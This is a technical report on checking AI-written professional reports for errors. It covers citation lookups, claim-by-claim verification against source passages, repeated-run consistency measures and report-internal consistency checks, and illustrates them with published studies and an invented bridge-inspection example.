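In this report, citing a real source did not mean that a claim was accurate. A lookup that applied GPTZero's standard would have flagged 11 citations whose sources supported the text, mostly because of a wrong title or author. It would have passed two citations whose sources did not support the text at all, because GPTZero accepted a wrong author in one and a wrong year in the other. A stricter lookup would have flagged those two, but only for the wrong author and year, not for the lack of support. The verdicts are GPTZero's own, and it had to guess which source many of the citations meant.

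The same pattern is clearer in four reports from PwC Middle East. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* article on PwC judged only four citations to be fake, but it found many real sources that did not contain what the reports attributed to them. One report put the number of public charging points in China at 13 million and cited the International Energy Agency, whose figure was 3.58 million. Another described governments in four countries as users of a PwC framework that none of the cited pages mentioned. eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* says the *Financial Times* also checked these findings. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* quotes PwC's response that it has quality control processes that it expects all its people to follow.

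In November 2026, GPTZero flagged 31 of 245 citations in three papers linked to Accenture. Despite its headline, Tech Times UK's *Accenture's AI Report Contained 31 Fake Citations* (2026) notes that GPTZero's definition includes real publications with wrong titles, dates or authors, so the 31 are not all invented studies. Two of the papers were by Accenture researchers but were not official company publications. The third, a joint report with IE University on agriculture, had 15 flagged citations out of 89. Accenture blamed human error for the mistakes in that report and found no evidence of AI hallucinations, but declined to explain how it reached that conclusion. The cause hardly matters to an editor, because looking up a reference can reveal that it was invented whether a person or an AI wrote it.

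### What a lookup would have caught

A lookup has to compare the whole reference with the catalogue entry. Searching for an author's name alone would not have caught the Canadian papers, because the researchers were real. One of the fake citations in the PwC reports named a real journal, *Applied Sciences*, and partly matched a real article, but had the wrong authors and date. A program that checked only whether the journal existed would have missed it too.

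The published errors differ in which check would expose them:

| Error | Result of a full lookup | Check that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Canada: real researchers, invented paper | Fails | The lookup itself |
| Deloitte Australia: invented quotation from a judgment | Passes if the case is real | Text search in the judgment |
| PwC: 13 million charging points | Passes | Number matching against the cited figures |
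| KPMG: real article about UBS, cited for AI agents | Passes if it ignores the wrong author | Comparing the claim with the article |
| Accenture: African cocoa study, cited for Colombia and Ecuador | Passes if the details are right | Comparing the claim with the study |

Checking dates would have helped with another KPMG citation, a 2019 press release offered as evidence that a Japanese railway company uses AI agents. A program could reject it with a rule that no source from before 2023 can support a claim about such agents. But someone would have to write that rule in advance, and it would not catch a newer press release on the wrong subject.

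Simple programs can miss errors like the one in the Accenture claim, which credited AI with detecting a cocoa disease in Colombia and Ecuador with 99.1 per cent accuracy. According to GPTZero, the cited study was about cocoa in Africa. If the study does contain the figure 99.1, number matching would pass the sentence. A list of allowed countries would not catch the error either, because Colombia and Ecuador both grow cocoa. Only a person or a model that reads the relevant passage of the study and compares it with the whole claim, including the place, can find the error.

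## Checking each claim against the source passages

A claim check compares every statement in the report with the source passages. The verifier can judge only the text it receives, so much of the work is preparing each claim and finding the right passage.

### Four steps and the errors they introduce

Suppose the invented bridge draft reads "The inspector examined pier 2. It has lost 12 mm of section, up from 8 mm in 2024." The check of the first measurement would go like this:

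| Step | Result | Error the step can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Split the text into claims | "It has lost 12 mm of section" | A lost date, condition or "may" |
| 2. Restore the context | "At the latest inspection, pier 2 had lost 12 mm of section" | The wrong pier in place of "it" |
| 3. Find passages that could support the claim | "Section loss, per cent of original cross-section. Pier 2: 12 (2024: 8)" | A passage about another pier or year |
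| 4. Label the claim supported, contradicted or not found | Contradicted | A missed unit, or a fair paraphrase rejected |

Strictly, the passage shows only that the record gives a percentage. On a plate 100 mm thick, 12 mm would be 12 per cent, so a verifier that doesn't also receive the plate's thickness may return "not found", though either label sends the claim for repair.

Language models now split text into claims fairly reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 split claims and found one factual error, though another 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 segments of veterinary answers, including five slight changes of meaning. Most of the problems were minor, but changing "may need repainting" to "needs repainting" can matter in a report. The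 system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore keeps negations, quantities, dates and expressions of doubt. Its splitting model receives only the draft, so the sources can't influence how it words a claim.

Restoring the context sometimes fails because the text does not make clear what "it" refers to. The prompt in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lets the model answer "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing. In a report, the model should also receive the section heading, since a heading such as "Condition of pier 2" may be the only place that names the pier.

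If the draft cites numbered extracts, the third step can check each claim against its cited extract first and search the rest of the source set only if that extract doesn't support it. If another passage does, the claim can stay but needs a new citation. The wording of the search query also matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, had a model write a search query for each claim, and F1 fell by 4.8 points when they searched the web with the claims themselves. A false claim is a particularly poor query because it contains the error. Searching for "pier 2 had lost 12 mm" would favour the paragraph on plate thicknesses in millimetres, whereas "section loss pier 2" would favour the table.

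A true claim can fail the check because the search returned the wrong passage. Suppose the draft correctly gives the loss as 12 per cent, but the search returns the 2024 record, which gives 8 per cent. The verifier labels the claim contradicted, and a better verifier might well do the same. Including the date in the claim and reading more than one passage both help. The *Retromorphic Testing* system checks a claim against separate pieces of the retrieved text, then against the whole text, using the first result only as a hint.

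Wrongly approving a claim is more dangerous than wrongly rejecting one. If the faulty "12 mm" came from a passage that had lost its table heading, searching the same index again may return the same passage. The verifier then has the figures without their unit and may approve the claim. The verifier should therefore receive more of the source than the writing model did, such as the whole page.

### How verifiers reach a verdict

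*FActScore* (2023) popularised checking texts claim by claim. It splits a text into short facts and reports the share that a chosen knowledge source supports. Omissions don't lower the score, so a model can raise it by writing less. *MiniCheck* (2024) used GPT-4 to write realistic errors and trained a 770-million-parameter model on them. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy at one four-hundredth of the cost.

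They also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of claims that people have labelled as supported or not. Its leaderboard, *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, measures faithfulness, meaning whether evidence documents support a statement, not whether the statement is true. The score is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of supported claims accepted and the percentage of unsupported claims caught. Guessing scores 50. A later 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scores 77.4, and the best single model in November 2026 scored 79.5, so newer models have gained only about two points.

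Four kinds of verifier are now in use:

| Kind | Example | Text it can read at once | Cost | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | DeBERTa-v3-large, 435 million parameters | Short passages; it cuts off longer ones | Runs in under 1 GB of graphics memory | None, only probabilities |
| Fine-tuned reasoning model | HalluGuard, 4 billion parameters | Up to 32,768 tokens | Small enough for a company's own server, but writes out its reasoning | A written justification |
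| Decision model | Jev 1.13.0 | About 1,100 tokens per request in the test below | $0.05 per 1,000 claims | None, only a choice and its probability |
| General model as judge | GPT-6 Astra | Usually whole documents | $8.93 per 1,000 claims | On request, at extra cost |

An entailment model reads a passage and a claim together and outputs the probabilities that the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It learned this from many labelled pairs of sentences. It is fast because it doesn't write any text, but an editor sees only the probabilities.

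In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict on a claim, using almost no human labelling. Llama-3.3-70B rewrote about 86,000 web documents in various styles and wrote one claim for each. Half the claims were supported by the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter were unsupported. A large and a very small Qwen model then each judged every claim and justified the verdict. The researchers kept a pair of answers only if the large model's verdict matched the intended label and two other models both preferred the large model's answer. They trained the 4-billion-parameter model on the remaining 75,360 pairs to favour answers like the large model's.

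HalluGuard averages 75.7 on LLM-AggreFact, compared with 73.8 for the same model before training. On RAGTruth, the part of the benchmark closest to a grounded pipeline, it gained only 0.3 points, to reach 84.0. It caught 984 of the 1,266 hallucinations there but also flagged 1,396 supported claims, so 59 per cent of its flags were false alarms. It flagged only 9 per cent of the supported claims, but these outnumbered hallucinations by twelve to one. Most claims in a decent draft will also be supported, so false alarms could be common there too.

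Switching off the written reasoning lowered the average score to 67.6, though some of that drop may come from answers in the wrong format, which Bergeron and colleagues counted as errors. HalluGuard merges contradicted and unsupported claims into one label, so an editor has to read the justification to learn whether the source contradicts the claim or doesn't address it.

A verifier's justification can be wrong even when its verdict is right. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a test with the claim "Water boils at 100C" and a document that gives 212F. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck rejected this true claim. A reasoning verifier with only 1 billion parameters accepted it, but its reasoning first equated 100C with 100F before converting correctly. *ThinknCheck* (2026) also describes a 1-billion-parameter reasoning verifier.

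A general language model needs no training for the task, only a prompt such as:

> Decide whether the passage alone supports the whole claim. Check the subject, figure, unit, date and strength of wording. First copy the words that decide the matter, then answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not found". A claim that is true but missing from the passage is "not found".

Decision models, which several companies released in 2026, answer a question by choosing from a fixed list and giving a probability for the choice. They now hold the top five places for single models on LLM-AggreFact. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares one of them, Jev, with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims. Balanced accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3 for Jev and 73.8 for GPT-6 Astra. Jev approved 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra approved 28 but rejected 25 more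 supported claims than Jev.

At these prices, checking a report of 300 claims once would cost about one cent with Jev and $2.68 with GPT-6 Astra. Longer passages and repeated checks would cost more, but probably still far less than an hour of an engineer's time. The choice for a specialist report should therefore depend on how many errors each model misses. Do Rosario and Atef also tried sending GPT-6 Astra only the claims Jev was less confident about. This cut the cost to $2.92 per 1,000 claims but let through 19 per cent of the unsupported ones, compared with 14 per cent for GPT-6 Astra alone. Jev's confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes, since choosing at random which claims to send worked about as well.

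None of these scores comes from specialist reports, so miss rates in law and medicine need to be measured separately. *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) lists encoders, fine-tuned checkers and a general model among its verifiers, so medical researchers have not settled on one kind of verifier either.

### When splitting claims helps

Splitting a sentence into parts takes extra steps, and a strong model might do as well by checking the whole sentence. The evidence suggests that splitting helps mainly when each part is checked against its own source passage.

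Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 complex rumours from Twitter, which they had split into 1,169 parts. Annotators marked whether each part was true and which sentences in news articles showed it. Qwen3-14B then judged the whole rumours:

| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumour and all its evidence | 0.564 |
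| The parts with correct labels, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| The parts with correct labels, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |

The first gain could be chance, but when the model had to label the parts itself, the second row's method scored an F1 of 0.434, much worse than no splitting. With separate evidence for each part, F1 was still 0.596. In a larger collection of claims from many fields, splitting without labels or separate evidence lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. For a report, these results favour checking each part of a claim against its own extract rather than against all the extracts.

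Splitting claims also seems to make a check stricter. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) describe a system, sold by their company, that checks each part of a claim with two decision models. It also uses a general model unless both decision models confidently classify the claim as supported, and it counts a contradiction only when two models agree. Across the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, the system caught 77 per cent of unsupported claims and accepted 82 per cent of supported ones. One of the decision models, when given whole claims, caught 67 per cent and accepted 89 per cent.

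The gain was largest for summaries of full news articles, where typically one detail among several sentences was wrong. The system caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, compared with 21 for the decision model alone. It did worse on claims from Wikipedia, accepting only 71 per cent of the supported ones compared with the decision model's 88, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or did not confirm a claim when a trivial detail was missing. The general model did almost as well by itself. On a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 79.6 after reading each whole claim once, while the full system scored 80.0, a difference that could be chance. With a strong judge, the main benefit of splitting claims may be that the editor can see which part failed.

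### HallDetect: one contradiction flags the text

Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, present HallDetect, which runs on a single consumer graphics card. It works in five steps:

1. A small language model copies up to ten claims from the text, under instructions not to correct them.
2. The system divides the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts. This gives up to 31 overlapping windows, from the whole document down to a few sentences or one.
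3. DeBERTa compares every claim with every window. The claim's score s is the highest probability of support minus the highest probability of contradiction. The two may come from different windows.
4. The system combines the scores of the n claims into 1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n). If any claim scores zero or less, it sets the combined score to 1.
5. It flags the text if the combined score is at least 0.5.

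Suppose that for "pier 2 had lost 12 mm" the highest probability of support is 0.30 and the highest probability of contradiction is 0.85 (both numbers are invented). The claim scores 0.30 − 0.85 = −0.55, so HallDetect flags the text even if the sources fully support the other claims. It can also show the editor the window that produced the 0.85.

The combined score is less reliable for unsupported claims. If no window mentions road salt, the claim that it caused the corrosion might get 0.06 for support and 0.02 for contradiction, which gives a score of 0.04. If the text also contains two claims that each score 0.9, the combined score is 0.68 and HallDetect flags the text. If it contains nine such claims, the combined score is 0.34 and the text passes. An editor should therefore see every claim's score. A single verdict would also be of little use for a long report, because with a false-alarm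 rate of 5 per cent per claim and independent errors, 100 correct claims would trigger at least one flag more than 99 per cent of the time.

Oukelmoun and colleagues ran HallDetect with three small language models from 2024 as claim extractors. The ranges below cover all three:

| Texts | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.58–0.64 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.73–0.77 |
| Dialogue summaries | 0.21–0.22 | 0.82–0.95 | 0.33–0.36 |
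| News summaries with planted errors | 0.53–0.62 | 0.86–0.95 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Answers to biomedical questions | 0.31–0.51 | 0.89–0.98 | 0.46–0.67 |

HallDetect missed few faulty texts, but about 40% of its flags on news summaries and nearly 80% of its flags on dialogues were false. It checks each claim against up to 31 windows of source text, and misreading one window can be enough to make it reject a true claim. Pronouns also cause false contradictions when the extracted claim no longer shows whom they refer to.

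When DeBERTa compared each whole news summary with the whole article, precision was 0.83 but recall was only 0.52. Both the splitting and the window sizes differ in this comparison, so it is unclear which one raised the recall. DeBERTa also cuts off long input and may not have processed the ends of the 700- to 800-word articles. The same small language models, used as judges, had an F1 of 0.32 to 0.59 on these summaries. The researchers had compressed these models to save memory, so their scores are weak evidence of how a current general model would perform. The researchers did not compare HallDetect with MiniCheck, its closest rival.

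### Why similar wording is not support

A cheaper check measures how similar a claim's embedding is to those of the source passages. Goyal, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *SpecialtyScribe*, use this in a system that writes cancer patients' notes from recorded conversations with their doctors. One model first extracts the medical details, and a filter then tests each one before another model writes the note:

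1. If the detail appears word for word in the transcript, the filter keeps it.
2. Otherwise, the filter compares its embedding with those of transcript pieces of one, two or five sentences, and drops the detail if the best similarity falls below a threshold.
3. Among the details it has kept, it removes any that are similar to an example in the extraction prompt but not to the transcript.

The threshold in the second step has to be low, or the filter would delete "hypertension" when the patient said "high blood pressure". A low threshold also lets some hallucinations through, and the third step catches only those copied from the prompt's examples.

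Goyal and colleagues do not report how many hallucinations the filter caught. Removing the module that contains it lowered the experts' rating of the notes from 3.17 to 3.07 out of 4, on 21 conversations. The module also gives the writing model extra parts of the transcript, so the filter may not be the cause of this small difference.

Embedding similarity mostly reflects whether two texts are about the same thing, not whether one supports the other. "Pier 2 has lost 12 mm of section" and "Pier 2 has lost 12 per cent of its section" differ only in the unit and would probably have very similar embeddings. So would "the patient reports chest pain" and "the patient denies chest pain". An embedding check can find relevant passages, but a verifier still has to read them to decide whether they support the claim.

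Trained verifiers can make the same mistake. When Rao and Callison-Burch sorted the errors of their 1-billion-parameter verifier on LLM-AggreFact, the most common was accepting a claim because its wording resembled the document's. On scientific claims, though, the most common error was rejecting a claim because the document didn't spell out every part of it. The same verifier may therefore be too lenient on news and too strict on research papers.

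### Claims that no single passage supports

Some correct claims, such as the calculated rise in section loss at pier 2, do not appear in any single passage, and benchmarks reveal little about how well verifiers handle them. Rao and Callison-Burch studied GPT-4o-mini's reasoning on about 24,000 examples from LLM-AggreFact and found that most required only finding a matching piece of text. Multi-step reasoning appeared in at most about 0.9 per cent of the examples in any one dataset. They had excluded the fifth of examples on which the model disagreed with the human label, which may have removed some of the harder ones.

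Reports seem harder to check than the benchmarks. *DeepFact* (2026) tests verifiers on claims from long AI-written research reports. Its own verifier reached 83.4 per cent accuracy, almost 25 points above the best traditional fact-checker. How to check a claim that combines several passages depends on how the writer used the sources.

**Sums and comparisons.** The verifier needs every figure in the calculation. To check "risen by half", a model can confirm that 8 and 12 refer to the same pier and unit, and code can then do the arithmetic. Number matching alone is not enough. Hobbs and Hinson's system had a rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source, and it rejected 107 supported claims while catching 29 unsupported ones. On claims that required arithmetic, Rao and Callison-Burch found that both their small verifier and a specialised one with 7 billion parameters did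 little better than guessing.

**Syntheses.** A sentence such as "Pier 2 is corroding faster than the other piers because its drainage is blocked" needs corrosion figures for every pier and evidence that Pier 2's drainage is blocked. A verifier can check these parts separately and find them all supported, even if no document links the drainage to the corrosion. The word "because" adds a causal claim, which needs its own supporting passage. A developer could test a verifier on such sentences by following *SynClaimEval* (2025), which builds claims from chains of up to three links between people, places or things in different parts of a long document.

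To check a statement of absence, such as "The records mention no cracking at pier 2", the system has to search the entire source set for cracking and related words such as "fracture". A single passage that doesn't mention cracking can't establish the statement, even if it is true, and an entailment model will probably return "not found". After the search, the report should state what it covered, for example "The 2024 and latest inspection records mention no cracking at pier 2". This claim is weaker than "pier 2 has no cracks", which would need an inspector's finding.

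Source passages cannot fully support a professional judgement, such as an engineer's own recommendation that "Pier 2 should be repainted within a year". Hobbs and Hinson's system lists opinions and forecasts separately and does not score them. A verifier can still check the facts behind the recommendation, such as a 12 per cent section loss, but the engineer decides whether they justify repainting within a year. The verifier can also check whether any opinion credited to the inspector appears in the notes with the same degree of doubt.

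## Comparing repeated runs

A repetition check needs no retrieved passage, so unlike a claim check, it can't fail because the search returned the wrong one. The system runs the same task several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and keeps content that is consistent across runs. If errors are random, a finding from the sources should recur in most runs, while invented content should vary because nothing in the sources determines it.

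### When a majority vote helps

For a short answer such as a date or a measurement, the system can take a majority vote. If each run is right with probability p and the runs' errors are independent, the chance that most of n runs are right (for an odd n) is

Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Take p as 79.09 per cent, the accuracy of single runs in the catalyst study described below. With five runs, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct answers are 21.63, 40.91 and 30.95 per cent, which add up to about 93.5 per cent. Seven runs would reach 96.1 per cent and nine 97.6. If a single run is right only 40 per cent of the time and the wrong runs all give the same answer, five runs lower the accuracy to 32 per cent.

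The gain depends heavily on whether the runs make their errors independently. Suppose something in the prompt makes the model get the same 15 per cent of the facts wrong in every run, and it is right 93 per cent of the time on the rest. A single run would still be right about 79 per cent of the time, but a vote of five would reach only about 85 per cent, and more runs would not help.

The invented bridge shows both outcomes. Here the model drafts the same section five times from a passage that has lost its table heading:

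| Run | Section loss at pier 2 | Cause of the corrosion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 mm | Road salt |
| 2 | 12 mm | Not given |
| 3 | 12 mm | Blocked drainage |
| 4 | 12 mm | Not given |
| 5 | 12 mm | Road salt |

No cause appears in three of the five runs, so the vote removes both invented causes. All five runs give the section loss in the wrong unit, so the vote keeps that error. Their agreement is not independent evidence, because they all used the same faulty passage. Repeating the search as well, with different queries or passage sizes, would give at least some runs a chance of retrieving the heading.

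### A literature review built on five repeats

Chemical engineers at Tianjin University used repetition on a large scale in 2023, when they had Anthropic's Claude 2 review research on catalysts that turn propane into propylene. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Review Generation Method Based on Large Language Models*, first described the system, and a journal version followed as *Automated literature research and review-generation method based on large language models* (2025). The system worked in five steps:

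1. It searched leading chemistry journals and filtered 1,420 results by title and abstract, which left 343 articles.
2. The model put 35 questions to each article in five groups of seven, and answered each group five times. That produced 8,575 answers.
3. The model merged the repeated answers and dropped irrelevant ones, leaving 2,783 usable combinations of question, answer and citation.
4. From these it wrote nine versions of each of 35 paragraphs, then scored them to choose the best.
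5. A program rejected any paragraph with the wrong format or with a DOI (the permanent identifier of a published article) that was not on the list of sources.

The model needed 875 attempts to produce the required 315 paragraphs, and 36 per cent of them passed. A formatting error was enough for rejection, so the other 64 per cent did not necessarily contain hallucinations. In the third step, a model merged the answers instead of counting them as votes, so the voting formula describes that step only roughly.

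To measure errors, a doctoral student who specialised in these catalysts checked the merged answers for 25 randomly chosen articles against the articles themselves. The student found no invented content in the 875 answers, 35 per article. Wu and colleagues concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the risk of hallucination at this stage was below 0.5 per cent, and they cite this as grounds for running the system without human intervention.

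### What the 0.5 per cent covers

The published percentages fit only one set of whole numbers, so it is possible to derive the counts behind them:

| Outcome | Answers |
|---|---|
| The model extracted relevant content correctly (true positive) | 50 |
| The model missed relevant content or extracted only part of it (false negative) | 37 |
| The model correctly found nothing to extract (true negative) | 788 |
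| The model invented or distorted content (false positive) | 0 |

If no errors are found in n cases, the true error rate may still be above zero. The Wilson interval, a standard method, puts its upper limit at 3.84/(n + 3.84) for 95 per cent confidence. With n = 788, the limit is 0.485 per cent, exactly the figure in the paper. The headline figure is therefore based on the 788 cases in which the article did not address the question and the model correctly reported this.

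Readers of the review need to know how often the extracted content is wrong, because only that content can appear in it. There were 50 correct extractions and no wrong ones, so the same method gives an upper limit of 7.1 per cent on the error rate. We calculated this limit for this report; it does not appear in the paper. Some of the 37 false negatives were partial extractions, which also contained no invented content. If all 37 were partial extractions, the limit would fall to 4.2 per cent, still more than eight times the headline figure. The true rate may be much lower than either limit, but 25 articles are too few to show it.

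The system also extracted only 57 per cent of the relevant content in full. Wu and colleagues deliberately tolerated omissions to avoid false statements. That may be reasonable for a review of hundreds of articles, where another paper may well make the same point, but it would be a poor choice for a bridge inspection, where a single record may contain the only measurement of a pier.

Field researchers also traced the citations in the finished reviews and reported that the statements matched the original articles. This is encouraging, but the study gives no error rate for these answers before merging, so it doesn't show how much repetition contributed.

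### What repetition changed in data extraction

A second part of the study does allow a before-and-after comparison. The model extracted 14 properties of each catalyst, such as its composition and performance, again with five repeats. The student checked the results for 25 articles, a total of 1,750 single answers and 350 merged ones.

| | Single answers | After merging five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.09% | 93.71% |
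| False-positive rate | 35.34% | 18.75% |
| Reported values that were wrong | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| Recall | 85.68% | 98.43% |

The false-positive rate here is false positives divided by the sum of false positives and true negatives. The third row, which is 100 per cent minus the published precision, is closer to what a reader would experience. The accuracy after merging is very close to the 93.5 per cent that the voting formula predicts, so most of the errors in single answers evidently varied between runs.

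By the counts implied in the table, 18 of the 268 reported values were still wrong, typically because the number was right but the unit or definition was not. Repetition therefore worked well against missed values and random mistakes, but not against the kind of error in the bridge draft. Claude 2 is an old model, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

### From votes to measures of agreement

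A program can count how many runs produce "12 per cent", but exact matching misses sentences that express the same finding in different words. Two methods from 2023 compare meanings instead. According to *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), one of them, SelfCheckGPT, samples several outputs and measures how well they agree, because hallucinated statements often differ from one sample to the next.

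Semantic entropy does the comparison in groups. The system samples several answers to a question, puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, and calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group. Suppose eight of ten answers about the invented bridge give the loss as 12 per cent, in various wordings, and two give it as 12 mm. The shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and H is 0.50 with natural logarithms. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is zero. If they form five groups of two, H is 1.61. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

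A long report needs a score for each claim. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* compares several ways to produce one. One of the best splits the original text into claims, samples more texts from the same prompt, and uses an entailment model to estimate the probability that each sample supports each claim. A claim's score is its average probability across the samples.

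The researchers tested this with five models, which wrote biographies and lists of scientific and geographical facts from memory. They evaluated the scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best method for each combination of model and dataset reached between 0.67 and 0.80. More samples improved sentence scoring, but the gain was negligible beyond five samples. *IUQ* (2026), which uses a different method to score claims in long texts, also found that the number of samples had a noticeable effect.

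A claim-level version of semantic entropy, which turns each claim into a question and compares repeated answers, did much worse. Many claims are hard to turn into good questions. "What did the inspector find at pier 2?" could have several correct answers, so disagreement would not reveal an error. "Has pier 2 lost 12 per cent of its section?" contains the answer.

In one test, deleting the less consistent half of the claims raised accuracy from 72 to about 90 per cent. Out of 100 claims, this filter would keep 50, about 45 of them correct, and delete about 23 false claims and 27 true ones. Losing those true claims could leave serious omissions in a specialist report, so it is safer to send claims with low agreement to a claim check than to delete them.

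None of these models had source documents. In a grounded pipeline, all runs use the same extracts, which should make correct claims more consistent but could also make errors more consistent.

### Errors that repeat even without a faulty passage

Some errors recur in every run even when no document has misled the model. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on trivia and science questions, looking for cases where a model's normal answer and 15 further samples were all wrong in the same way. In larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, but the number of repeated errors was the same or slightly higher. If this pattern continues, comparing repeated runs will miss a growing share of errors as models improve.

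Semantic entropy separated correct answers from errors that varied between runs well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For errors that repeated across runs, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This is almost inevitable because the entropy is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer 16 times.

Strong agreement can therefore be misleading. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 people had collected for a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 per cent of cases, and in 48 per cent of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini gave less consistent answers but was about as accurate. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and these questions are harder than reading a figure from a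 table, so the 48 per cent is not an estimate of how often a current model writing reports would be wrong when its samples agree.

Part of the agreement came from the layout of the question. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's majority choice kept the same content in only 56 per cent of cases. A report pipeline could also shuffle the extracts between runs, so that claims that depend on their order would lose votes.

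Agreement between runs can still save computation. In a simulation, stopping as soon as the samples reached a consensus required 60 per cent fewer samples than always taking 50, with the same error rate.

Whether sampling can reveal an error depends on what caused the error. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors caused by missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, distraction by the prompt and unstable reasoning. Sampling works best for unstable reasoning, and comparison with evidence works best when the model's knowledge is unreliable. In one case of distraction, a prompt ruled out Eric Clapton but mentioned his record label, and the model still named him. For such errors, the researchers remove the phrase that most affects the answer and check whether the answer changes. In the bridge example, deleting the paragraph of plate thicknesses might stop the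 model from writing "mm".

Rewording the question is a simpler variation. In *ChatGPT Inaccuracy Mitigation during Technical Report Understanding*, Tamanna, Uddin and colleagues (2024) built CHIME, a system that altered questions about software bug reports to test ChatGPT's answers. CHIME improved on plain ChatGPT by 30.3 per cent, but it also processed the bug reports before passing them to ChatGPT, so the gain does not show how much the altered questions helped.

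### Asking a different model

Errors that one model repeats may not be shared by another, so *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) applies voting and semantic entropy to groups drawn from 15 models. *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) tests the key facts in a text by asking questions about them and comparing the answers within one model and across several.

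How much this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistake, and published figures seem to conflict. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made only 9.6 per cent of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B made repeatedly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined 2,485 pairs of models on questions from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. More accurate pairs agreed on their errors more often.

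The 9.6 per cent is a share of all of one model's repeated errors, including those on questions the other, larger model answered correctly, whereas the 60 per cent covers only questions that neither model answered correctly. The first kind of figure is more useful to someone adding a second model to a pipeline, because it estimates how many errors the comparison would miss. But the 9.6 per cent comes from a single pair of models, and a pair with similar abilities could share more errors.

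Multiple-choice questions also produce some agreement by chance, especially if one wrong option is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) adjusts for how strongly each question's wrong options attract models. Ding used a similar adjustment on 46 questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong answer on 10 (67 per cent), compared with an expected 31 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 71 per cent, compared with an expected 38 per cent. With Claude Opus 4.7, it was 50 per cent, compared with an expected 27 per cent, but this was based on only 12 questions, so the difference could be due to chance. Some of the questions may have had incorrect answer keys, which would make correct models appear to share an error.

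A second model from another company is therefore worth trying, but its agreement is weaker evidence than the voting formula implies. It would also help little with the bridge's missing heading, because two models given the same faulty passage could easily guess the same unit.

### Comparing the parts of one report

A report often states a finding more than once, for example in a table, the body and the summary, and these statements can disagree. If the body of the bridge report gives the loss as 12 per cent and the summary gives it as 12 mm, at least one is wrong. Finding the conflict requires only one draft and no source passage.

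*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (Warr, Anthony and colleagues, 2026) tested this on cancer scan reports from Oxford hospitals. These reports list detailed findings and end with a short conclusion. The researchers planted errors in copies of the conclusions from 3,000 real reports by swapping left and right, changing the location or severity of disease, or replacing the whole conclusion. Several models then judged whether each conclusion matched its findings.

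The best prompted model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, missed 15.4 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 14.2 per cent of the original reports. A model with only 15 million parameters, trained on about 25,000 reports from the same hospitals, missed 5.3 per cent and wrongly flagged 5.8 per cent. The smaller model had an advantage because its training included planted errors of the same kinds, and training Llama on the task eliminated the difference. When the researchers left certain severity words out of the planted errors in training, the smaller model's detection of errors with those words fell by 1.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

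Small changes to the prompt had large effects. Gemma 3, another general model, wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the original reports when the prompt listed the answer "consistent" before "inconsistent", and 71 per cent when it listed them in the reverse order. Anyone using such a check should therefore test the exact prompt on reports known to be sound.

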